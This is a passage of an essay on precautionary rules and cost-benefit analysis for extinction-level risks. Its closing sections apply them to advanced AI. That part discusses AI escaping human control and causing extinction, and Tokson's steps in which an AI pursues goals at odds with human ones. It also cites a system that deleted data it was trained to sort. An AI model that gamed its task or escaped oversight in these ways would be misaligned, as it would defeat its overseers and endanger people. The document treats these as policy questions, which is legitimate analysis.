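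A thought experiment about two hazards could settle most of this disagreement. Both have the same expected loss, including all later effects, but only one does permanent damage. Research will reveal nothing about either before it strikes, and neither can happen twice. Anyone who would pay more to prevent the permanent damage should be able to name a loss that the calculation left out. If they can't, permanence matters only because it affects severity, option value and the chance to learn.

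### Three views of the probability floor

Thierer's condition of high probability excludes any hazard below a fixed threshold, however many people it might kill. Posner still counts risks below one in a million, but he sharply cuts the value of a life for them. The one-in-a-million extinction falls exactly at that threshold. If the risk is slightly higher, and each of 12 billion present and future lives counts for the $2 million he uses for a likelier asteroid strike, eliminating it is worth $24 billion. For a slightly lower risk, each life counts for $50,000 and the total falls to $600 million. Posner meant the lower value as a minimum, but a tiny change in an estimate that nobody can make precisely still changes the result 40-fold.

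A fixed probability floor can also leave out most of the expected harm. Parson puts the expected toll from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of them from the largest and rarest impacts. A floor of 1 in 10,000 a year would exclude nearly all of those deaths.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the minimum probability for taking a danger seriously should fall as the stakes rise. He reasons that people should take more care to avoid an error when its consequences are worse. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophe is far worse than wrongly investigating one, so Price puts a much heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the danger.

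This follows from expected value. Suppose it costs $10 million to investigate a hazard, and the investigation would show how to prevent the harm at no further cost. The investigation is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is higher than $10 million divided by the loss. For a loss of $1 billion, the minimum probability is 1%. For the deaths of everyone alive, valued at $6 million each, it is about 1 in 5 billion.

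Price's own figure is harder to defend. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treats this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species (he has AI in mind). But a flight puts far fewer people at risk. If a flight with 100 people on board may have a 1-in-10-million chance of killing them all, the same expected number of deaths for eight billion people would allow a risk of only 1 in 800 trillion. Nobody could show that a new technology is that safe. Applied consistently, Price's principle would rule out practically any risk of extinction, however small.

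Price sets a minimum probability for taking a risk seriously, while Thierer sets one for restricting a technology. A government could therefore investigate the one-in-a-million risk of extinction without accepting an expensive ban. Price and Thierer still disagree about who has to prove what after the investigation, since Price would want strong evidence of safety before anyone dismissed the danger.

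Posner, Sunstein and Wiener mostly set no minimum probability and let the probability determine how much to spend, although Posner discounts very small risks. As Posner writes in the Project Syndicate column, the fact that a catastrophe is unlikely "is not a rational justification for ignoring the risk".

The best argument for a fixed floor is that people estimate tiny probabilities badly. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, and the crews died on two of them, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate. This record is a good reason to distrust very low estimates, but rounding the managers' figure down to zero would have made their mistake worse.

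Research can also lower an estimated probability enough to make a floor unnecessary. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* cites NASA figures that by 2011 astronomers had tracked about 93% of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre and had found all those wider than ten. This work eliminated much of the estimated risk. Other hazards are harder to survey, but where a survey is possible, it is a better way to handle a disputed probability than an arbitrary cutoff.

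### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Without a minimum probability, a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability. In the debate over climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the chance of extreme warming could dominate a cost-benefit calculation. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that such a disaster would require improbably high climate sensitivity, improbably high damage and governments that stayed improbably complacent as the danger became obvious. He also objected, according to the blog post *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology*, that Weitzman's theorem implied spending $10 trillion to prevent an asteroid strike with odds of one in 100 billion. If only the people now alive count, at $6 million each, preventing that strike is worth $480,000. Spending $10 trillion would be justified only if the loss were a trillion trillion dollars.

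Rendall (2017), in the workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, explains that if a loss is literally infinite, any chance of it, however small, makes the expected loss infinite. High emissions might lead to a ruined planet, but emissions cuts might conceivably lead to a depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. Both policies then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing them this way gives no reason to prefer either. Rendall thinks Weitzman meant only that the loss could be enormous. If it is finite, probabilities matter again, and high emissions are much more likely than cuts to cause lasting ruin.

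Rendall develops an example of Weitzman's to show why a less likely theory can still determine the right choice. A homeowner can pay $200 a year for an extra $500,000 of fire insurance. One adviser puts the annual chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, and the homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is right. The expected annual payout is about $230, so she should buy the insurance even though she thinks the reassuring adviser is probably correct.

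The problem remains even when the loss is finite. Suppose someone keeps exaggerating a story about a disaster, and each new version describes a loss 1,000 times larger but is only 100 times less credible. Each version then justifies ten times as much spending as the one before, so the least credible version justifies the most. The calculation gives sensible results only if credibility falls at least as fast as the loss grows. Nobody has data to show that it does, because nobody can observe how often such stories come true.

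An estimate may also be less certain than it looks. Physicists might calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster using a theory that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Checking the theory would be far more useful than refining the calculation. Price similarly asks whether people who dismiss a catastrophe have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

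Rendall responds to the exaggerated stories by restricting special precautions to a few threats with a well-understood causal mechanism, such as climate change and nuclear war. For most imagined disasters, people have no more reason to think that acting is dangerous than that refraining is, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. This would exclude most invented catastrophes without setting a minimum probability. *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* quotes the science writer Ronald Bailey, who asks why nobody applies Weitzman's reasoning to the chance that bad government policy will wreck civilization. Under Rendall's test, that reasoning should be applied to a particular policy if someone can explain how the policy would wreck civilization.

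The mechanism also gives researchers something to investigate. They can seldom tell whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion, but they can often test a step in the process that would lead to disaster. They can then lower their estimate of the probability if the step fails, or raise it if the step works. A good mechanism still doesn't show how much to spend on prevention, particularly when there are many such threats. Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down if it treats each possible catastrophe in isolation.

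### When nobody knows the odds

The critics disagree most about a credible extinction scenario whose probability is unknown. Sunstein would permit maximin, and with it the strongest precautions he allows, because the probability is unknown. Thierer would let the technology go ahead because nobody can show that the harm is highly probable. Graham would usually want more research, perhaps with an interim restriction.

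New information can therefore weaken or strengthen the case for a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $500 billion and would eliminate the danger. While the odds are unknown, maximin may support it under Sunstein's rule, but Thierer's rule can't, because it requires better information. If researchers then find that the chance is one in a million, eliminating the danger is worth $48 billion, and Sunstein could support the precaution only by adding a premium of more than nine times that amount. If they instead find that the chance is 60%, even Thierer could accept it.

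Sunstein's rule also gives people who want to regulate an incentive not to find out how likely the harm is, as Waldron's criticism of worst-case thinking suggests. Thierer's rule gives that incentive to the company that makes the technology, because studying the danger might produce the evidence needed to restrict it.

The lack of a known probability is weak evidence of whether a danger is real. Sunstein's 2024 article explains that the odds may be unknown because the event is unprecedented, because the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can predict, or because too many factors affect the outcome. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, also notes that catastrophes are often hard to quantify because they are unprecedented or extremely rare, and warns that ignoring them could seriously distort an analysis. A rule that counts unknown odds against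 action will therefore tend to exclude genuine catastrophes. Invented catastrophes also lack known odds, so a rule that counts unknown odds in favour of action needs another way to exclude them, such as Rendall's test.

Insurers side with Sunstein to some extent. According to a chapter on insurance in the book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, underwriters add a charge for uncertainty, which can be the largest part of the price when they have few past claims to go on. A saying in catastrophe reinsurance, "nothing is less than one on line", means that the yearly premium should never be less than 1% of the possible payout. By that rule, a policy that pays $100 million would cost at least $1 million a year, even if a computer model put the chance of a total loss at 1 in 1,000.

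This is evidence that people with money at stake treat ignorance as a reason for caution, but it doesn't supply a rule for governments. A society can't avoid all risk the way an insurer can turn away a customer. Pricing the deaths of everyone alive as if they had at least a 1% chance of happening each year would also justify spending up to $480 trillion a year, several times what the world produces.

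### Whether a range of probabilities reconciles them

Sunstein treats uncertainty as a continuum. An estimate that puts a probability between 1.99% and 2% is practically a known risk, while one that puts it between 1% and 99% is close to complete uncertainty. If regulators can usually give some range, the rules might lead to the same decision more often than they seem to.

A precaution that costs $100 billion and would eliminate a chance of extinction breaks even if that chance is about 1 in 480,000, if we count only people now alive and value each life at $6 million. The table compares expected value, which Posner, Wiener and Graham use in different ways, with maximin and a strict reading of Thierer's conditions. It leaves out premiums and assumes that the precaution creates no dangers of its own.

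| What people know about the probability | Expected value | Maximin | Thierer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1% and 5% | Take the precaution | Take it | Do not |
| Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million | Too expensive | Take it | Do not |
| Between 1 in 100 million and 1% | No clear answer | Take it | Do not |
| Nothing | No clear answer | Take it | Do not |

Sunstein accepts break-even analysis for bounded uncertainty, so he can agree with the others when the range lies entirely above or below the break-even point. He would therefore have good reason to reject maximin in the second row, unless he thought a very large premium was justified.

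The disagreement returns when the break-even point falls inside the range of probabilities. This will often happen with an unprecedented hazard, because people can seldom show that its probability is above some minimum. A near miss, or an experiment showing that the dangerous mechanism works, would be a reason to raise the lower end of the range, and a survey like the one that found the large asteroids would be a reason to reduce the upper end. Either change could settle the matter without an exact probability if it moved the whole range to one side of the break-even point.

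Without such evidence, the choice between maximin and waiting depends on which mistake would be worse. Price's argument about burdens of proof favours precaution here, since needlessly spending $100 billion is a much smaller mistake than allowing an extinction. The argument would be less persuasive if the precaution cost far more or could itself cause a catastrophe.

Sunstein's position still conflicts with a strict reading of Thierer's, which rules out the precaution even in the first row, where the expected loss is at least $480 trillion. The disagreement could end only if better estimates showed that extinction was likely, or if Thierer gave up high probability as a separate condition.

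## How much precaution may cost, and whether the exception survives the critics' own objection

Once a hazard qualifies for the exception, officials still have to choose a response. They might fund research, restrict the activity while the research continues, or ban it permanently, and these measures differ enormously in cost. The critics explain in much more detail when extra precaution is justified than how much to take.

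### Limits on cost

When nobody knows the odds, Sunstein requires that the cost be "not huge" or, in his later wording, that precaution not lead to extremely significant losses, but he gives no figure. Posner and Graham compare the cost with the expected benefit, and Wiener does the same after adding a premium. All three would therefore accept a huge cost if the catastrophe was likely enough, and reject a small one if it was very unlikely. Wiener and Thierer also ask whether the measure, whatever it costs, would create new dangers comparable to the one it removes.

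Two examples in Sunstein's 2024 article show how hard his limit can be to apply. In one, a technology might cause exceptionally serious harms of unknown probability, and banning it would cost $900 million in lost benefits, which a rich country can easily afford. In the other, the harm could be anything from nothing to human extinction, and a ban could cost anything from nothing to $2 trillion in lost benefits. Nobody knows which outcomes are more likely. If "not huge" refers to the largest possible cost, Sunstein's limit rules out bans on most promising technologies. If it refers to the likely cost, officials need probabilities that they lack.

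### When the precaution could be a catastrophe too

Sunstein's complaint that the strong principle forbids every option also applies to an exception for catastrophes if the precaution could itself cause one, as with Wiener's asteroid mission. Sunstein recognizes the difficulty. He lists the creation of new uncertain risks among the serious problems with trying to eliminate the worst case.

The objection is still weaker here than it was against the strong principle, because few precautions could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Nearly all regulation costs money, and by the estimates Sunstein used for arsenic, every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory spending leads to one additional death. One possible death is enough to trigger a principle that covers any risk. But a precaution would have to cost between $1.4 trillion and $10 trillion to cause 200,000 deaths, roughly Sunstein's threshold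 for a catastrophe, in this way. A cheaper precaution could cause a catastrophe only by some other means, which an opponent would have to explain.

Sometimes an opponent can explain it. Suppose a company has engineered a soil microbe that could greatly increase harvests but might also spread and ruin farmland. Without the microbe, the world is more exposed to crop failures. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

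| | Deaths in the best case | Deaths in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the microbe | 0 | 500 million |
| Ban it | 50 million | 400 million |

Maximin favours the ban, but only because one rough guess is 100 million deaths higher than another. If a new study raised the worst case under the ban to 600 million, maximin would favour the microbe. Comparing worst cases is a good way to choose when one is far worse than the other. Sunstein's 2024 conditions for maximin include such a difference, so his clearest case for maximin doesn't include the microbe.

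Wiener would look for a measure that reduces both dangers. For example, the company might be able to design a microbe that dies every winter, so that farmers get most of the extra food and the microbe can't spread far. This would be much better than either option in the table, but such a design may not exist.

If nobody finds one, the critics can accept that the exception gives no answer. Officials can't follow a rule that forbids every option, but they can follow one that sometimes gives no answer and use another method in those cases. The exception would still be useful whenever only one side carries a credible risk of catastrophe. But it wouldn't help with some of the most important choices, and Sunstein has no settled method for them. His 2024 article ends with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help", addressed especially to decision theorists.

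### The proportionality reply

Some defenders of the precautionary principle think a sensible version never had this flaw. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that precautions should be proportionate, which for him requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that the same version would also count against. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. The Rio text, which Sunstein quoted when he first made the paralysis argument, already covers only "cost-effective measures".

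Suppose a version of the principle applies to any catastrophe for which scientists can describe a credible mechanism. Unlimited greenhouse gas emissions could cause such a catastrophe, but so could an immediate ban on all fossil fuels, because farms, hospitals and heating systems would stop working. The principle therefore can't justify the ban. A carbon tax that rises over 30 years would be expensive, but it is much harder to describe a credible way for it to cause a catastrophe, so the principle can justify the tax.

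This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every precautionary principle leads to paralysis. But people had proposed the kind of principle Sunstein criticized. Neither Brent Blackwelder's demand for evidence that damage will not occur nor the Wingspread statement included a test of proportionality.

Consistency also can't settle every case. It works when the danger is more severe than any danger from the precaution, or better supported by evidence. If scientists find both worst cases in the microbe example equally credible, a principle that covers one also covers the other, and Steel's approach gives no more guidance than Sunstein's.

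Steel and Sunstein are therefore closer than they might seem, and they disagree mainly over cost. Efficiency identifies the cheapest adequate precaution but doesn't show whether it is worth its price. If a version of the principle covers only catastrophes, the consistency test rules out a precaution for its cost only when that cost would itself be catastrophic. By the estimates above, that might mean several trillion dollars, and Sunstein would probably set a much lower limit.

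### Whether a strict cost limit makes the exception trivial

A strict cost limit raises the opposite objection, that the exception permits only precautions nobody would oppose. Sunstein responded by allowing maximin even when people care about what they give up, but he later added his own limits, which could make the exception trivial again.

Whether they do depends on the price. The table lists precautions that would each eliminate an extinction threat of unknown probability, and shows how likely the threat would have to be for each to break even. The calculation includes only the eight billion people now alive, at $6 million per life.

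| Cost | Break-even probability | Result under Sunstein's 2024 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 48 billion | Take it, as almost anyone would |
| $50 billion | 1 in 960,000 | Take it, although some people would object |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 9,600 | Probably no answer, because the loss is extremely significant |

The exception isn't trivial for a precaution that costs $50 billion. Someone who guesses that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 million would value the precaution at only $4.8 billion and oppose it. Sunstein would let officials go ahead, because nobody has good grounds for that guess. His reply therefore works for precautions of moderate cost. But he doesn't say how high a moderate cost can be, so an opponent of almost any expensive precaution can argue that the losses would be extremely significant.

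Sunstein's condition that the possible gains not be hugely different restricts the exception more. A ban on a promising technology will usually fail this condition, because the best case with the technology is so much better than the best case without it. Most precautions that pass will cost money but leave the technology available, such as monitoring, safety tests and vaccine stockpiles. Governments often refuse to pay for these, so an argument for them is still useful, but they are much milder than the bans people tend to associate with maximin. Sunstein can support stronger measures, since his conditions are not strict requirements, but the conditions then no longer show how much precaution is justified.

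### Farber's α-precautionary principle

Maximin ignores the best cases, and Sunstein brings them back in as a limit on when to use it. The Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber includes them in the rule itself. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposed an "α-precautionary principle" for decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities. It takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. The harm it assigns to a course of action is

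α*H*<sub>W</sub> + (1 − α)*H*<sub>B</sub>

where *H*<sub>W</sub> is the harm in the worst case, *H*<sub>B</sub> is the harm in the best case, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the decision maker's pessimism. A benefit counts as a negative harm. If α is 1, only the worst case matters and the rule becomes maximin.

Farber's main example is climate change. He supposes that the worst case is the collapse of civilization, a loss of $1,000 trillion, and that the best case is a $1 trillion benefit from warming. He sets α, the weight on the worst case, at 0.01, so the best case gets 99 times as much weight. The harm from doing nothing is then 0.01 × $1,000 trillion − 0.99 × $1 trillion, or about $9 trillion. Farber concludes that even a very optimistic government should invest heavily in reducing emissions.

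That conclusion depends more on α than he suggests. With these figures, doing nothing counts as harmful only if α is above about 0.001. A weight of 0.01 is a lot to put on the end of civilization, even though it sounds optimistic. If α were one in a million, the worst case would contribute only $1 billion, and doing nothing would appear to bring a net benefit of almost $1 trillion.

The rule can also give an answer for the microbe. The weighted toll is 500α million deaths if officials allow it and 400α + 50(1 − α) million if they ban it. The two are equal when α is one third, so officials should allow the microbe if they give the worst case less weight than that, and ban it if they give it more. Under maximin, the choice depended entirely on a small difference between the worst cases. Farber's rule also counts the 50 million lives that the microbe would save in the best case.

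However, α looks much like a probability. If the best and worst cases were the only possible outcomes, a government that set α at 0.01 would choose exactly as if the worst case had a 1% chance of happening. Milton Friedman would have seen this as confirmation that people can't avoid assigning odds. Farber can reply that α describes officials' attitude rather than the world, so they can choose it without pretending to know the odds. But it is hard to see how they could defend 0.01 over 0.0001 without some idea of how likely the worst case is.

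Farber's better arguments for the rule are practical. Officials have to answer three questions that voters can understand: what is the best plausible outcome, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should we be? The White House could publish standard values of α and ask agencies to justify any departure from them. This would show how pessimistic officials are being, which maximin and a vague cost limit both hide. The rule would also leave a lot of power with whoever decides which worst case is plausible, because replacing a loss of $1 trillion with one of $1,000 trillion affects the result as much as multiplying α by 1,000.

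Farber applies the principle less strictly to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a billionth of a metre. It might lead to new cancer treatments and cheap clean water, but some nanomaterials have damaged the lungs of mice and the brains of fish. Because the best case is so good, he would not try to stop research and development. He would fund safety studies and, until more is known, restrict uses that might expose the public. Graham accepted similar interim restrictions, though for different reasons.

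In his 2022 paper, Farber also describes a version of the rule that adds a third term for the expected value of the outcomes between the extremes. This makes better use of what people know, but it works only if someone can estimate the probabilities of those outcomes. He thinks no single method has yet proved best for every situation.

### Several catastrophes at once

All these rules apply to one catastrophe at a time. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that evaluating catastrophes separately can lead to bad decisions even when the odds and costs are known. Suppose society faced 100 possible catastrophes and could avert each by permanently giving up 5% of its consumption. Averting each one might seem worthwhile by itself, but averting them all would leave people with only 0.6% of what they now consume.

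The problem can arise with just two catastrophes. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, each will halve future consumption unless society prevents it, and preventing each costs 35% of consumption both now and later. They measure welfare as −1/(consumption now) − 1/(consumption later), so a loss lowers welfare more when people have less. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
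|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

While society faces both catastrophes, people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert either one, so averting each one seems worth the 35% it would cost. But once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only 33%, so it should stop there. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) explains that people will tolerate more risk once they have removed one great danger.

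Evaluating catastrophes in isolation can lead to too little precaution as well as too much. Suppose two catastrophes are approaching, and averting each would cost 37% of consumption. An analyst who considered only one of them would value averting it at 33% and recommend doing nothing. But with both approaching, averting one is worth 40%, so society should pay to avert one of them.

Martin and Pindyck's main result is a formula for choosing among any number of independent catastrophes that may strike repeatedly. For each catastrophe, let *w* be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to avert it, and τ the share that averting it would actually cost. They convert these into a benefit *B* and a cost *K* in terms of welfare:

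*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−η) − 1 and *K* = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Here η measures aversion to risk and is greater than 1. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of (1 + the sum of the *B*s) divided by the product of the (1 + *K*)s. Because the benefits add up while the costs multiply, each additional project needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost. A society already averting one catastrophe with benefit *B*<sub>1</sub> should avert a second only if the second's ratio is above 1 + *B*<sub>1</sub>.

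It may even be wrong to start with the most valuable project. In another of their examples, η is 2 and there are three catastrophes. Averting the first would cost a third of consumption, and people would give up half to avert it. Averting each of the others would cost 20%, and people would give up 37.5%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, which scores 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the second and third scores highest, at 1.41.

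This matters for Wiener's worry about multiplying scenarios, because many small precautions can have the same effect as a few large ones. If society faces many identical catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%, it should avert only about 17 of them when η is 2, and about six when η is 4. Posner's and Graham's methods would approve averting all of them if applied to each separately.

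Martin and Pindyck also applied the formula to seven real hazards, using figures they describe as rough. Considered alone, each hazard would be worth more to avert than it cost. With η at 2, society should avert a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe is unlikely but very severe in their model, so it matters more to a society that is more averse to risk. The figures are too speculative to guide policy, but they show that two governments with the same evidence could reasonably choose different precautions.

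The model also supports Wiener's preference for measures that reduce several risks. With η at 2, the benefit-cost ratio is about 3 for preventing nuclear terrorism and 1.6 for preventing bioterrorism. A single policy that prevented both at the cost of preventing only one would have a ratio of about 4.6.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is adequate when precautions are few and cheap. A single payment of $50 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of the world's annual output, so it would barely change the value of other projects. If η is exactly 1, the value of each project doesn't depend on the others, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works even for large projects.

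The formula doesn't extend easily to the cases where Sunstein's and Farber's rules are meant to help. It requires a known rate for each catastrophe. With η above 1, an event that reduced consumption to zero would also be infinitely bad, so the model can't be used to compare extinction with anything else. Even so, a government that used maximin or Farber's rule on one hazard after another could commit itself to more precautions than it could afford. Sunstein's requirement that precautions not take money from more pressing problems is meant to prevent this. To apply it, officials have to rank the problems, including those whose odds they don't know.

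## Which versions of the exception cover advanced AI

Many researchers worry that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. Such an event has no precedent and no agreed probability, and preventing it might mean giving up a very useful technology. The critics' exceptions therefore differ in whether they cover advanced AI, and a single exception can support one measure against this danger but not another.

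### What the critics have said about AI

In 2024 Sunstein made it clear that he thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He also distrusted the argument that AI will be safe because earlier technologies did no horrific harm. But he warned that eliminating AI's worst case would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He still listed AI among the dangers for which strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of catastrophe are unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn.

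He did not name any measures, and he does not think every use of AI calls for this reasoning. If some use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of $600 million to $500 billion, he would reject a ban without asking about probabilities.

According to Parson, Posner set superintelligent machines aside in 2004 because it would take decades of scientific advance for them to become a real threat. He did not think the idea absurd. In *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a page of quotations collected by the research institute MIRI, he writes that robots with more than human intelligence might arrive within "decades, not centuries". He thought they might care as little about people as people do about other primates, and could be destructive without being conscious. He also suggested that slowing technology down might be the right response to scientific accidents, including those involving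 AI.

Posner's reason for leaving AI out mostly no longer applies. Two of the decades he cited have passed, and AI now does original research. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Giblin Lecture by Australian minister Andrew Leigh at the University of Tasmania, uses superintelligence and bioterrorism as its two case studies. Anyone applying Posner's method today would have to analyze AI along with asteroids and engineered germs.

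Wiener and the law professor Arden Rowell draw lessons for AI from climate policy in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025). Their 2026 article on emerging technologies recommends adaptive regulation with extra planning for extreme outcomes. Thierer opposes a precautionary default for AI. A 2023 study from the R Street Institute, the think tank where he works, noted that some people worry most about runaway AI, while others worry more that the United States will fall behind China.

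### What a precaution would have to achieve

Posner prices extinction at $600 trillion, so a $60 billion precaution breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000, for example from 1% to 0.99%.

Posner's price of $50,000 a life is probably too low for AI, even by his own method. He uses it only when the annual risk is below one in a million, and most published estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. He used $2 million a life for a more likely asteroid strike. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses about $10 million, the usual figure in American policy, though that is high for a worldwide average.

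The table applies each value to the 12 billion present and future lives that Posner counts. The last column covers a halt to AI development that would sacrifice $30 trillion in benefits, a figure invented for this example.

| Value per life | Cost of extinction | Break-even reduction for a $60 billion precaution | Break-even reduction for a $30 trillion halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $600 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
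| $2 million | $24 quadrillion | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 800 |
| $10 million | $120 quadrillion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4,000 |

Jones finds a strong case for spending to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head in the United States. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Leigh notes in his lecture that the baseline version of the model, in which people care only about themselves, supports spending more than 8% of GDP.

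All of this assumes that the spending would reduce the risk. Parson objected to Posner that if no available measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero, however terrible it would be. Nobody has measured how much $60 billion would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The break-even figure is still useful because, unless the risk is minuscule, a reduction of 1 in 400,000 is a low target for a programme with any real effect.

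Raising the value of a life also raises the cost of a halt if AI would have saved lives. If the halt delays medical advances that would have prevented 100 million deaths, then at $2 million a life those deaths add $200 trillion to the $30 trillion of lost benefits, and the halt has to cut the probability of extinction by about 1 in 100 to break even. At $10 million a life the figure is about the same, because lives now make up almost all of the value on both sides of the comparison. The argument for a halt then depends much less on the value of a life than on how many people AI would save and how likely it is to kill everyone.

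### Whether anyone can estimate the odds

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using estimates of extinction risk from AI. They point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents, but AI has caused no extinctions to count. Scientists can calculate the odds of a large asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Nobody has a comparable way to predict how AI will develop or how governments will manage it, so forecasters can only guess.

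Their guesses differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that lasted months and included both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. These were their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
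| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants had incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI, and a new tournament might produce different ones.

Checking the forecasters' records would not show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event, and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

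A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable, since others can check who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. But predicting AI progress well is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

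The disagreement among forecasters matters little for a cheap precaution. If extinction would cost $24 quadrillion and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is right, the $60 billion precaution has to eliminate only about 1/1,500 of the risk to be worthwhile. However, if the halt would eliminate the risk but cause 100 million deaths and cost $30 trillion, it is worthwhile at the AI experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters' median. And if the true probability is one in a million, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not rule out, even the $60 billion precaution is not worthwhile, because eliminating the whole risk would be worth only $24 billion.

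The law professor Matthew Tokson answered them a few weeks later in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, including pandemics and climate change. He thinks they can follow maximin when a new technology carries more than a trivial risk of catastrophe. California's SB 1047 would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced models. Tokson considered the bill a small step in the right direction, but the governor vetoed it later that month.

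Tokson also thinks that people can roughly estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. He breaks extinction into three steps: someone builds AI more capable than people, the AI pursues goals that conflict with human goals, and humans die out as a result. Each step has precedents. AI already outplays people at chess and Go. One system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead. Other species have gone extinct 100 to 1,000 times faster than usual since humans came to dominate the planet. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives an estimate for extinction.

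Breaking the problem up shows where people disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose two people both think there is a 90% chance that someone will build such an AI. One puts the chance of conflicting goals at 2% and the chance that extinction follows at 1%, so her estimate of the overall risk is about 1 in 5,600. The other puts them at 60% and 50% and gets 27%. The precedents don't resemble this case closely enough to show which estimate is more accurate.

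Tokson relies heavily on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. In the tournament, however, the AI experts' median was 3%, so fewer than half of them gave 10% or more. Surveys of experts are enough to show that the danger is credible, which is all that Sunstein's plausibility threshold requires, but they are not precise enough to show whether a halt would do more good than harm.

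Tokson's two arguments are also in tension. If the experts' 10% estimate is reliable enough to act on, a government doesn't need maximin, because ordinary expected value already supports enormous spending. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates have no sound basis, AI is the kind of danger for which Sunstein proposed his exception. Their argument is therefore a serious objection to a cost-benefit case for restricting AI, but it strengthens the case for maximin.

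Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that conclusion, because they think a government should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Phillips-Robins, who wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis for AI as for other extreme risks, would add that a regulator who leaves AI alone is already acting as if the danger were small. But Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a guess used to justify coercion needs a different standard of evidence from a private guess.

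They recommend rejecting restrictions on AI development and adopting policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible, such as, perhaps, better defences against cyberattacks. This rule is easy to defend to a sceptic, but it means the danger of extinction can never justify a policy that would not be worthwhile anyway. They also believe that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. They might reply that it is easier to judge whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than how large the risk is, but they would still need evidence that restrictions raise the risk.

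### How each version applies to extinction

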